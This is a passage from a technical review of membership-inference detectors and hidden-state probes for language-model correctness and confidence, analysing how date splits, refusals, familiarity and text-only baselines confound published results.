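| Detector | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the text | 0.52 | 0.68 |
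| Min-K% Prob | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Loss compared with a second model's loss | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Duan and colleagues explain the rise by overlap in wording. Over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original non-members also occurred in the training data, compared with 14% in the later articles. To check this explanation, they selected same-period non-members with at most 20% overlap. The AUROC of average loss rose from 0.52 to 0.67, although the period had not changed. The detectors therefore seem to respond to unfamiliar wording, which is common in new text but also occurs in old text, much as a familiarity probe responds to an obscure athlete from the 1950s.

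In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the date explanation more directly. Min-K% Prob had an AUROC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA but about 0.5 when separating Wikipedia text in the Pile's training portion from Wikipedia text in its validation portion. They then replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the validation portion, which Pythia had never trained on. Both groups were now non-members and differed only in age, so a real membership detector should have scored 0.5, but Min-K% Prob still scored 0.7.

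Models can still keep some trace of individual texts, though the signal from a single text was much weaker than the benchmark scores had suggested. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved when a model went through its training data more times. They think detectors scored poorly on Pythia partly because it had seen most texts only about once. Maini and colleagues could also tell training from validation data by combining weak signals from several detectors over about 1,000 texts.

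### A classifier that never uses the model

Two other groups asked how well a classifier could do on these benchmarks without any access to the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, built one that looks only at which words a text contains:

1. Take equal numbers of members and non-members, and set aside 20% of the texts for testing.
2. List the words that occur in at least 5% of the remaining texts.
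3. Count how often each listed word occurs in each text. Ignore word order.
4. Fit 500 small decision trees to these counts. Each tree asks at most two questions in a row about a text, such as whether "2023" occurs in it.
5. Average the trees' outputs to score the held-out texts, and calculate AUROC.
6. Repeat with other random splits, then check which words mattered most.

This classifier would score about 0.5 if the members had been chosen from the texts at random. On WikiMIA it scored 0.99, and the most useful words were years such as 2014, 2022 and 2023. On the books from Shi and colleagues' test it scored 0.94, partly because the way contractions like "didn't" were written in the excerpts had changed. On random splits of the Pile, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

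Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, used even simpler rules. One rule finds every date in a text and predicts "member" if none is later than 2022. With the threshold set so that 5% of WikiMIA's non-members are wrongly flagged, this rule finds 52% of the members. The best published detector found 43%, although it had access to the model's probabilities. The table compares the best detectors with Das and colleagues' best model-free methods on five of their eight datasets:

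| Dataset | Measure | Best detector | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books before and after 2023 | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, with later non-members | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, with later non-members | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, February and March 2023 | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

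These results show that the score is no evidence of memory, because a word counter can reach the same score without it. They don't alone prove that the detectors were using dates, since a detector could reach 0.75 by detecting real memory on a dataset where a word counter also reaches 0.75. Maini and colleagues' swap is stronger evidence about what Min-K% Prob was measuring.

Narrowing the gap in dates helped less than researchers had hoped. The last row of the table comes from an attempt to remove the problem by comparing arXiv papers from February and March 2023. But OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

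Meeus and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of Project Gutenberg books from an earlier study led by Meeus. That study had matched members and non-members by original publication year, between 1850 and 1910. The word counter still scored almost 1, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its books. Even after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of each book, the word counter scored 0.89. Filtering can also create differences between members and non-members. After Duan and colleagues removed Pile non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, the word counter's AUROC on the strictest version rose as high as 0.86, depending on the source.

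### Detectors that read activations

The detectors above use a model's output probabilities. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, argued that such outputs are superficial and used a linear probe on hidden states instead. They collected texts the model had not seen, either published after its release or written by ChatGPT, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of them. They then trained a logistic regression on the copy's hidden states to distinguish that half from the other, and applied this probe to the original model.

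The copy trained on randomly chosen texts, so date could not predict the training labels. But date could predict the labels in both test sets, WikiMIA and ArxivMIA. ArxivMIA is a new benchmark that compares abstracts in an older training dataset with abstracts published from 2024 onwards. A probe can learn a direction for whether the model trained on a text and still give higher scores to old text in general, if old text lies further along that direction.

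Liu and colleagues' method closely resembles a confidence probe. They placed each text in a prompt that asked whether the statement was correct, and took the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would answer. On ArxivMIA, this prompt raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.59 for a small model. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, objects that a hidden state taken at that point may reflect how well the model can judge the text. A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will also answer them better, so a probe might detect the better answers rather than the memory behind them. A membership probe can therefore pick up confidence, which is the reverse of a confidence probe picking up novelty.

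In *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025) used the activity of individual neurons to detect training data. They ran 100 training texts and 100 other texts through the model and counted a neuron as active when its output exceeded a threshold. A "member neuron" was active at least 1.5 times as often on the training texts, and a "non-member neuron" at least 1.5 times as often on the other texts. For a new text, they calculated the share of each group that was active in the ten most informative layers, then divided the member share by the non-member share. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

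Tang and colleagues recognised the problem with dates and built a test set, CCNewsPDD, entirely from news articles from August 2017. The models had trained on this news collection, so the researchers made non-members by altering half of the articles. In one version they translated the articles into French and back, in another they masked 15% of the tokens and had a language model fill the gaps, and in a third they had a language model rewrite the text. This removed the difference in date but introduced a new one, because only the non-members were machine-altered.

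The table gives AUROCs for both methods and, where Meeus and colleagues tested it, for their word counter. The first two rows use test sets split by date.

| Test set | Probe (Liu and colleagues) | Neurons (Tang and colleagues) | Word counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ArxivMIA, OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| PubMedQA questions, seen once in training | 0.54 | – | – |
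| CommonsenseQA questions, seen twice in training | 0.52 | – | – |
| August 2017 news, translated and back, Pythia 2.8B | 0.65 | 0.92 | – |
| August 2017 news, rewritten, Pythia 2.8B | 0.91 | 1.00 | – |

The question sets in the third and fourth rows are the best test of memory. Another group had deliberately put known questions into a model's training data, so Liu and colleagues could compare them with other questions from the same sources. On these sets, the probe did better than the output-based detectors but was barely above chance.

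Tang and colleagues' main results don't include a text-only baseline, so the near-perfect scores on the altered news are hard to interpret. Duan and colleagues had already found that when they replaced a few words in a training text, detectors often classified it as a non-member more confidently than they did real non-members. The neurons might likewise respond to slightly unnatural wording. Running the same articles through a model with different training data would help to settle this, as it would for Ji and colleagues' headlines.

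Braun tried to correct activation probes for such surface differences by comparing a probe's accuracy across layers. Hidden states at the input layer contain little beyond the words themselves, so any extra accuracy in deeper layers might come from memory. But surface differences can also become easier to read in deeper layers. On a date-split test, the accuracy of Braun's baseline for surface differences varied by up to 29 percentage points between layers.

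After correcting for this, Braun found no significant sign of memory in four well-matched comparisons from the Pile or in deliberately contaminated models. One result lost significance, with p rising from 0.0075 to 0.0745, once Braun included the uncertainty of the correction itself. The correction varied so much that the tests could have missed a weak signal, and Braun leaves open whether models have a direction for texts they have seen. Ferrando and colleagues' familiarity features differ from such a direction because they respond to well-known names that occur in thousands of texts.

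### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Date-split benchmarks remained in use after 2024, partly because closed models left few alternatives. For this reason, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, include WikiMIA and a 2024 update of it, though they acknowledge the problem with date splits. Their detector gives a model the first half of a text, samples many continuations, and measures how much of the real second half the continuations reproduce. They also built a harder test from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one edited in 2024 or later.

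On the date-split update, the detector's AUROC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. On the paired versions, it fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and stayed at 0.64 for LLaMA. GPT-4 therefore seemed to reveal more of its training data than LLaMA on the first test but less on the second. GPT-4 may know more about old events, which would help it complete old articles whether or not it had memorised them. Some of GPT-4's drop could also come from the shared text in each pair, which makes the two versions harder to tell apart.

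Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, still lead with date-split results and put those on same-period Pile data in an appendix. Their detector adjusts a model's loss for how uncertain the model was about each token. It averaged 0.70 on WikiMIA and 0.63 on a Stack Exchange benchmark. Meeus and colleagues' word counter had scored 0.99 and 0.61 on the same benchmarks. In a cleaner experiment, Ke, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo further on selected texts and compared these with held-out ones. The adjustment improved detection at intermediate amounts of training.

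*CheckMIABench* (2026) provides cleaner splits between training and non-training data for two families of open models, and verifies the splits with classifiers that don't use the models. It reports more limited performance for common detectors.

The most thorough attempt is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which used OLMo 2's public training data to match members with non-members on wording, on text quality where the developers had filtered for it, and on date where the texts had one. It discarded any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. After matching, a classifier using only word counts averaged an AUROC of 0.50. The best of 18 detectors averaged 0.68, so some signal remains even when word counts can't distinguish the two groups. Much of that signal came from curated mathematics problems, and no detector that worked without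 labelled examples averaged above 0.61 on ordinary pretraining text. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUROCs by as much as 0.42.

### Lessons for confidence probes

A probe that separates pre-cutoff from post-cutoff questions provides little evidence about the model's knowledge unless a text-only classifier does worse on the same questions. Ji and colleagues' headline probe has this weakness. Removing years from the questions would not fix this, because topics and phrasing also change over time. Researchers should also run the text-only classifier on the final set of questions, because filtering and rewriting can introduce new differences between the two groups.

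On WikiMIA, all the old texts are members and all the new ones are non-members, so a detector that uses only dates would have an AUROC of 1. Researchers had to build new benchmarks to compare members and non-members of the same age. With confidence probes, they can often calculate AUROC within each period from data they already have, because the labels come from marking each answer and models usually get some questions right and some wrong on both sides of the cutoff.

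A text-only classifier should score about 0.5 on a fair membership test, because the wording shouldn't indicate whether a text was in the training data. A score clearly above that means the test set is flawed. But a text-only classifier that predicts whether the model answers correctly can exceed 0.5 on a sound set of questions, because hard questions often look hard. A confidence probe therefore has to beat that classifier, and even then its advantage may come from the model's familiarity with the subject.

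The cleanest way to keep dates from confounding a test of membership inference is to choose at random which texts the model trains on. Researchers can't choose at random which questions a model answers correctly, so to test a confidence probe they have to compare right and wrong answers to questions of similar date and familiarity.

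## Tests that separate the cutoff from correctness

Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, uses obscure old facts to separate the cutoff from correctness. It has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B did very differently on its three categories:

| Category | Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, pre-cutoff | 143 | 89 | 54 | 0 | 62.2% |
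| Obscure, pre-cutoff | 153 | 51 | 102 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Post-cutoff | 488 | 95 | 246 | 147 | 19.5% |

One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in Qwen's training data, but Qwen confidently named another actor. Kazei calls such a fluent wrong answer a confabulation.

### Why the benchmark includes obscure questions

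Training and testing a probe on pre-cutoff questions alone requires plenty of right and wrong answers. The well-known questions supply only 54 wrong ones, but with the obscure questions, Qwen has enough, with 140 right and 156 wrong answers from before the cutoff. Testing on the obscure category alone removes much of the difference in fame between subjects as well as the difference in date.

The obscure questions do little to weaken the cutoff as a predictor on the full set. Of Qwen's 235 right answers, 140 are pre-cutoff, and so are 156 of the 549 answers that count as incorrect (wrong answers and refusals). A score that depends only on the side of the cutoff therefore has

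AUROC = ½ + ½ × (140/235 − 156/549) = ½ + ½ × (0.596 − 0.284) = 0.66

Without the obscure questions, the same calculation gives 0.68. Kazei also tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and their published accuracies imply much higher figures:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
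| AUROC from the cutoff alone | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of the rule "right if pre-cutoff" | 68.0% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of the correctness probe | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |

Llama's probe has the highest accuracy, but it beats the simple rule by less than 2 points. Llama answered only one of the 488 post-cutoff questions correctly and got about three-quarters of the obscure questions right, so the obscure questions do little to separate correctness from the cutoff for Llama. Whether a fact is obscure depends on the model, so a benchmark designed around one model's weak spots may not work for another.

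The cutoff also matters more in some subjects than in others. Qwen's accuracy in history fell from 77% before the cutoff to 10% after it, which gives a cutoff-only score an AUROC of 0.84. In science, accuracy rose from 29% to 42%, so the same score would have an AUROC of 0.43, worse than chance. Kazei attributes the rise to a few questions about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX whose answers Qwen had apparently learned in later training.

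### What the question's text predicts

Kazei compared each probe with four text-only classifiers. The first used the words and word pairs in the question, and the second used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added the category, which gives the side of the cutoff and a rough rating of difficulty.

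The table gives accuracies for Qwen, with the best text-only classifier for each task. For the cutoff task, Kazei excluded the fourth classifier because the category reveals the answer.

| Task | Always guessing the commoner label | Best text-only classifier | Probe | Probe's margin over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |
| Correctness, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
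| Correctness, pre-cutoff only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correctness, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

The probe detects the cutoff almost perfectly, but so do the text-only classifiers, and even the one that uses only words reached 94.0%. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, so a probe can score 98% without using anything the model represents about its training.

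The margins for correctness are no larger than the 3-to-6-point variation between the five test splits. They are also biased slightly upward, because Kazei reported the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four text-only classifiers. With shuffled labels, the choice of layer alone produced an average margin of 0.6 points. Kazei then repeated the comparison on 30 random subsets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. On all questions, the margin averaged 4.3 points and was positive in every subset. It averaged only 1.3 points on pre-cutoff questions and 1.0 on obscure ones, and both ranges included zero.

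Removing the post-cutoff questions is not enough to show that the probe measures self-knowledge, because a text-only classifier does almost as well on the questions that remain. On these, the probe's accuracy is 32 points above that of always guessing the more common label, and the classifier's is 29 points above. Subject matter probably explains much of the classifier's accuracy, since Qwen answered 77% of the pre-cutoff history questions correctly but only 27% of the cinema questions. Kazei also generated the questions from 21 templated files, so near-duplicates may appear in both the training and test splits.

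Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe other ways in which a question can give away whether a model will answer it correctly. A guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, while a guess on an open question is almost always wrong. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who worked in several, so a probe can learn which topics have bad answer keys. To estimate the model's own contribution, they use a subtraction much like Kazei's:

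contribution of the model's state ≈ score using state and question − score using the question alone

This difference measures how much a probe adds to what the text alone predicts, not what the probe reads. A model also has to work out its credence from the question. If Qwen lowered its credence whenever a question mentioned 2025, a probe that read this credence perfectly would do little better than a classifier that looked for "2025". Qwen's small margins therefore make the probe's 82% accuracy poor evidence that it reads credence, but they don't rule out that it does.

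### Refusals as a third signal

All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on post-cutoff questions, and nearly all began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Since refusals count as incorrect, a correctness probe can do well by detecting that the model is about to refuse, without detecting credence or novelty.

Suppose a score perfectly predicts whether a model will refuse a question but carries no other information. On Qwen, it would rank each right answer above the 147 refusals and tie it with the 402 wrong answers, so its AUROC would be (147 + ½ × 402) / 549 = 0.63. Llama refused about 500 of the 544 questions it failed to answer correctly, so the same calculation gives 0.96.

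Kazei trained a separate probe to tell refusals from wrong answers. On Qwen, the probe was 89.4% accurate, compared with 82.0% for the best text-only classifier. With only post-cutoff questions, so that the side of the cutoff did not vary, the accuracies were 87.0% and 77.4%. Gemma's hidden states added even more, 16.3 points. In these two models, the evidence that a probe reads something in the model beyond the question is much stronger for refusal than for correctness.

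To find out what the refusal direction represents, Kazei multiplied it by the matrix that Qwen uses to score possible next tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the usual first word of Qwen's refusals. Kazei then added the direction to the hidden states for 30 post-cutoff questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about as large as the hidden state, 97% of the responses began with a typical refusal word, up from 10%. Only 30% of the responses were refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the first word to be "As" without changing the hidden state produced a similar share of refusals (37%).

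A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of right answers correct. This direction therefore seems to control how a response begins, not whether Qwen can give the right answer. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. The largest push turned 17% of wrong answers into right ones, whether it went forward or backward.

A model's upcoming refusal to answer is a poor proxy for low credence. In one response, Qwen said there was no US Treasury Secretary as of January 2025. Kazei's judge counted this as a refusal, but it is a confident false statement, and Qwen gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.96.

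### Llama on older facts

ConfabQA is a weak test of Llama's probe because the correctness of Llama's answers follows the cutoff so closely. Only 57 of its answers to pre-cutoff questions were incorrect, 38 of them on obscure questions. On balanced subsets, the probe's average margins were 11.4 points for pre-cutoff questions and 12.3 for obscure questions, but both were consistent with zero when individual questions were resampled.

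Kazei therefore turned to two older sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. PopQA fills templates with facts from the database Wikidata. Both sets are older than the models, so the cutoff should hardly matter. The table gives the probe's margin over the best text-only classifier, in percentage points:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +5.8 | – |
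| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |

Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions and 32% of the TriviaQA questions, so its probe might have detected refusals here too. But excluding the refusals only reduced the margins to 20.8 and 17.7 points. About 83% of Llama's advantage therefore comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones among the questions it answered.

Familiarity could still explain much of that advantage. A model's hidden states contain information about which names are famous, which a classifier trained on the words of a few hundred questions can hardly learn.

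Kazei also trained a probe on each of the three datasets and applied it to the other two without adjustment. For Llama, the probes beat always guessing the more common label by an average of 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 points after transfer, keeping 81% of the margin. For Qwen and Gemma, the transferred probes did worse than that baseline on average.

A probe trained only on old facts can still respond to the cutoff. The probe trained on Llama's PopQA answers was right on 94.0% of ConfabQA, about as often as the rule "right if pre-cutoff". It must therefore have given low scores to most post-cutoff questions, though PopQA has none. Llama may have had low credence in its answers to both these questions and the PopQA questions it failed. But both groups may also have been unfamiliar to Llama, or Llama may have been about to refuse them, since this test included refusals.

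The only transfer that failed for Llama was from ConfabQA to PopQA, where the probe was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% for always predicting failure. A probe that had mainly learned the cutoff would fail this way, but a uniform shift in the scores between datasets could produce the same result.

### Stronger text baselines and larger models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with a stronger text-only baseline. An OpenAI embedding model turned each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learned from these whether a given language model would answer correctly. Embeddings can capture similarities between questions that share no words. The researchers trained both the classifier and the probe on TriviaQA, then tested them on other datasets. The table shows AUROCs for three of their six models, with the text-only classifier first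 and the probe second:

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.58, 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.58, 0.71 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.57, 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only classifier beat the probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B. This casts some doubt on Llama 3.2 3B's 21-point margin on the same dataset, because Kazei's baselines used words and simple features from at most a few hundred questions, while this classifier used embeddings of tens of thousands of questions. Kazei acknowledges that a better text classifier could probably extract more from the text.

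Generalisation is better evidence for the probes. On questions about birth years and cities, they beat the text-only classifier for all six models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned patterns specific to trivia questions, while the probe had found a signal of the model's own competence. The cutoff probably doesn't explain these results, because most of the questions are about long-settled facts.

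But familiarity also transfers between subjects, as Brzezinka found in the Bielik models. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers put the birth of A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, ten years too late. The researchers interpret this pattern as confidence, but a probe for fame would produce it too.

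Refusals complicate this study as well. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer, and the researchers counted these responses as wrong when training the probe. These responses scored even lower than other wrong answers. The researchers take this as more evidence that the direction captures confidence, but the probe could also have learned from its own training data to detect when a model is about to say "I don't know."

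The probes failed on school mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes trained on these problems did reasonably well, so hidden states do carry some information about success on them. But the directions learned from different datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, so a probe trained on trivia wouldn't pick up this information. Detecting whether a name is familiar would also help little in predicting arithmetic mistakes.

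A probe that reads only the question may also miss what happens while a model reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe's AUROC was only 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, while a small neural network reached 0.76. Some of the information is therefore in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Forecasts tend to need reasoning, so good results on trivia are weak evidence that the same probe would work on forecasts.

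### Hidden states from other models

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other language models as a control. For example, they trained probes on the hidden states of either Llama 3.1 8B itself or another model, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B, to predict whether Llama would answer correctly.

On full test sets, probes on other models' hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. Ji and colleagues had found much the same with Llama 2 and Mistral. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that a predictor trained on the past answers of several models could outperform predictors trained for a new model.

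Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference between how well a model's own hidden states and another model's predict its success. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal of Gemma's success would usually predict Llama's too. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have predicted Llama's success by detecting Gemma's failure. In this test, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The advantage was larger in deeper layers, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving facts from its own memory.

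This advantage is good evidence that hidden states contain some information about a particular model's chance of being right, but the advantage is small, and absolute performance on these questions was much lower. The same method could help separate the cutoff from correctness, because if two models had the same cutoff, novelty alone could hardly explain why only one answered a question correctly.

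### When the confound and the label coincide

Some test sets can't separate two explanations for a probe's accuracy, however researchers analyse them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems, split equally among deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could have been recognising the dataset.

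To test this, they used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They concluded that the original result came entirely from the format of the tasks.

The drop is largely built into the method. If the regression used only the dataset, it would predict the average hidden state of that dataset, leaving

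r = h − h̄_dataset

The average of r is then zero for all three datasets. Each dataset is also one type of reasoning, so the average is zero for each type, and a linear probe can barely separate them. This would happen even if the hidden states encoded the type of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence that the model encodes reasoning types, but it can't rule out that the model encodes them. Testing that would require deductive and inductive problems in the same format, much as ConfabQA has right and wrong answers from the same period.

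Sahoo and colleagues also pushed hidden states from one reasoning type towards another. The effect was not significantly larger than the effect of pushing in 20 random directions (p = 0.286). This test doesn't have the same flaw, but a null result with so few random directions is only modest evidence.

Subtraction works better when the nuisance variable and the label only partly overlap. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses it to remove the effect of prompt length. Long and short prompts both lead to some working programs, so information about correctness can remain. On ConfabQA, subtracting the effect of which side of the cutoff a question falls on would still leave plenty of variation in Qwen's correctness for a probe to detect. For Llama, correctness matches the side of the cutoff on all but 58 of the 784 questions, so the result would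 depend on those 58.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar overlap in research on whether models can report their own internal states. In an earlier experiment, a researcher at Anthropic asked Claude models whether they noticed an injected "thought", after adding a vector for a concept to their activations in some trials. The models detected some of these injections and rarely reported one in the other trials. But the trials with an injection were also the only unusual ones, so the models may have detected only that something was odd.

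Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept but nobody changed its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the original result, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer option, they couldn't distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Like the obscure questions in ConfabQA, these trials are cases where the two explanations predict different results.

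The paper also re-examines a task in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that used only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. In one version, the labels recorded whether a model relied more on its own knowledge or on contradictory evidence in the prompt. A classifier using only the embeddings of two names matched the models' performance, perhaps because those embeddings reflect how common the names are. Familiarity can therefore be mistaken for introspection, as well as for confidence.

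### Why the models disagree

In Kazei's results, Llama's hidden states seem to contain far more information about correctness than Qwen's. Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B, but its margin is close to the smaller Qwen's, so size is not the main reason for the difference. Refusals explain only about a sixth of Llama's margin.

Kazei favors training as the explanation. After pretraining, Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently but incorrectly. Doing this well requires some internal signal of whether the model is likely to be right. The technical reports for Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in their data and architecture, and nobody has yet compared versions of the same model with and without this training.

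Differences between the text-only baselines also explain part of the gap, and on PopQA they explain most of it. These are the accuracies without refusals, on balanced sets where chance is 50%:

| Dataset and model | Best text-only classifier | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
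| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

On PopQA, the two probes are only 3 points apart. Llama's margin is 17.5 points larger mainly because its success is harder to predict from the question's text. By this arithmetic, the baselines contribute about 14 of the 17.5 points on PopQA and 3.5 of the 8.4 points on TriviaQA, although Kazei argues that they don't account for the gap.

Qwen's correct answers may be easier to predict because it refused only 1.7% of the PopQA questions. A model that nearly always answers will sometimes guess correctly, especially on question types with few plausible answers. PopQA's templates make those types easy to recognise. Llama refused most of the questions, so fewer of its correct answers are likely to be lucky guesses. The difference in margins may therefore reflect when each model answers as much as what its hidden states contain.

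The results from larger models also make it unlikely that only Llama has a transferable signal. In the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the probe on Qwen 2.5 7B transferred from trivia to cities better than the one on Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.73). But Kazei's transfer test measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

### From settled facts to forecasts

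All of Kazei's models are far smaller than the ones people use for forecasting, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Kazei also did not check the answers to the questions systematically before the experiments, and 400 of the post-cutoff questions remain unverified. An automated audit of those 400 flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises, 43 ambiguous questions and 63 groups of near-duplicates.

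The dates matter more for the cutoff result. ConfabQA sets the cutoff at September 2024, but according to its own dates, 107 of the 488 post-cutoff answers were already true by then, so Qwen3 may have seen some of those events in training. The probe that identifies the side of the cutoff with 98% accuracy may also be partly detecting the kinds of subject that Kazei placed on each side.

Grading errors seem less serious. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including its own, and Gemini with web search agreed with 87% of the grades for Qwen's answers. The correctness probe's margin over the word-based classifier grew from 6.0 to 9.8 points with Gemini's stricter grades.

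Kazei also does not test whether a probe can separate right from wrong answers among post-cutoff questions alone, which is the test closest to forecasting. Qwen gave 95 right and 246 wrong answers to these questions, enough for a rough test. Llama gave only one right answer, which is too few.

Even that test would be about facts that people already knew when Kazei wrote the questions. One question was who won the 2025 Academy Award for Best Supporting Actor, and Qwen replied that there was no official announcement. A forecasting question would ask how likely each nominee was to win. Qwen might have a credence for each nominee, but the benchmark only records that it didn't name the winner, Kieran Culkin.

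## Probes on models trained to forecast

Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on forecasts in which the model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Eternis, which trains models to forecast. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments autonomously with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the designs and findings.

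The main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B (EF-8B). Eternis made it by training Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that prove right. EF-8B answered about 37% of the test questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

### Which questions are new to the model

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset Chandak and colleagues built from news reports. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article. A second model discarded unclear questions and chose the best one left. Over 40% of the chosen questions gave away the answer, and the second model rewrote these. Of about 745,000 candidates, 52,183 became training questions. Most prompts contain five excerpts from news articles published at least a month before the answer was known, so the model sees some news from after its cutoff.

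The training questions have answers dated from January 2024 to April 2025, and the 302 questions in the main test set have answers from May to August 2025. The base model, Qwen3-8B, came out on 29 April 2025, according to the model card of *cournot cold 8b*, so all the test answers date from after its cutoff. That cutoff is about June 2024, according to the card for *OpenForecaster-8B*, which Chandak and colleagues trained from the same base model, so the training answers probably fall on both sides of it.

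The training dates are also unreliable, because newspapers often report events late. For the test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find when each answer was first known, which removed 36% of the questions checked. They skipped this check for the training set to save money, so many of those answers were probably public earlier than their dates suggest.

A probe could thus learn to detect the cutoff from the training questions, but this wouldn't help it rank the test questions, because they all fall on the same side of the cutoff. The exact date could still help a little, since Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually from May to August. If it fell from 40% to 37%, 33% and then 30% (invented numbers), a score that depended only on the month would have an AUROC of 0.54, given the real number of questions in each month. Any result well above that needs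 another explanation, such as credence, familiarity, or the contents of the articles.

### Pooling the hidden states

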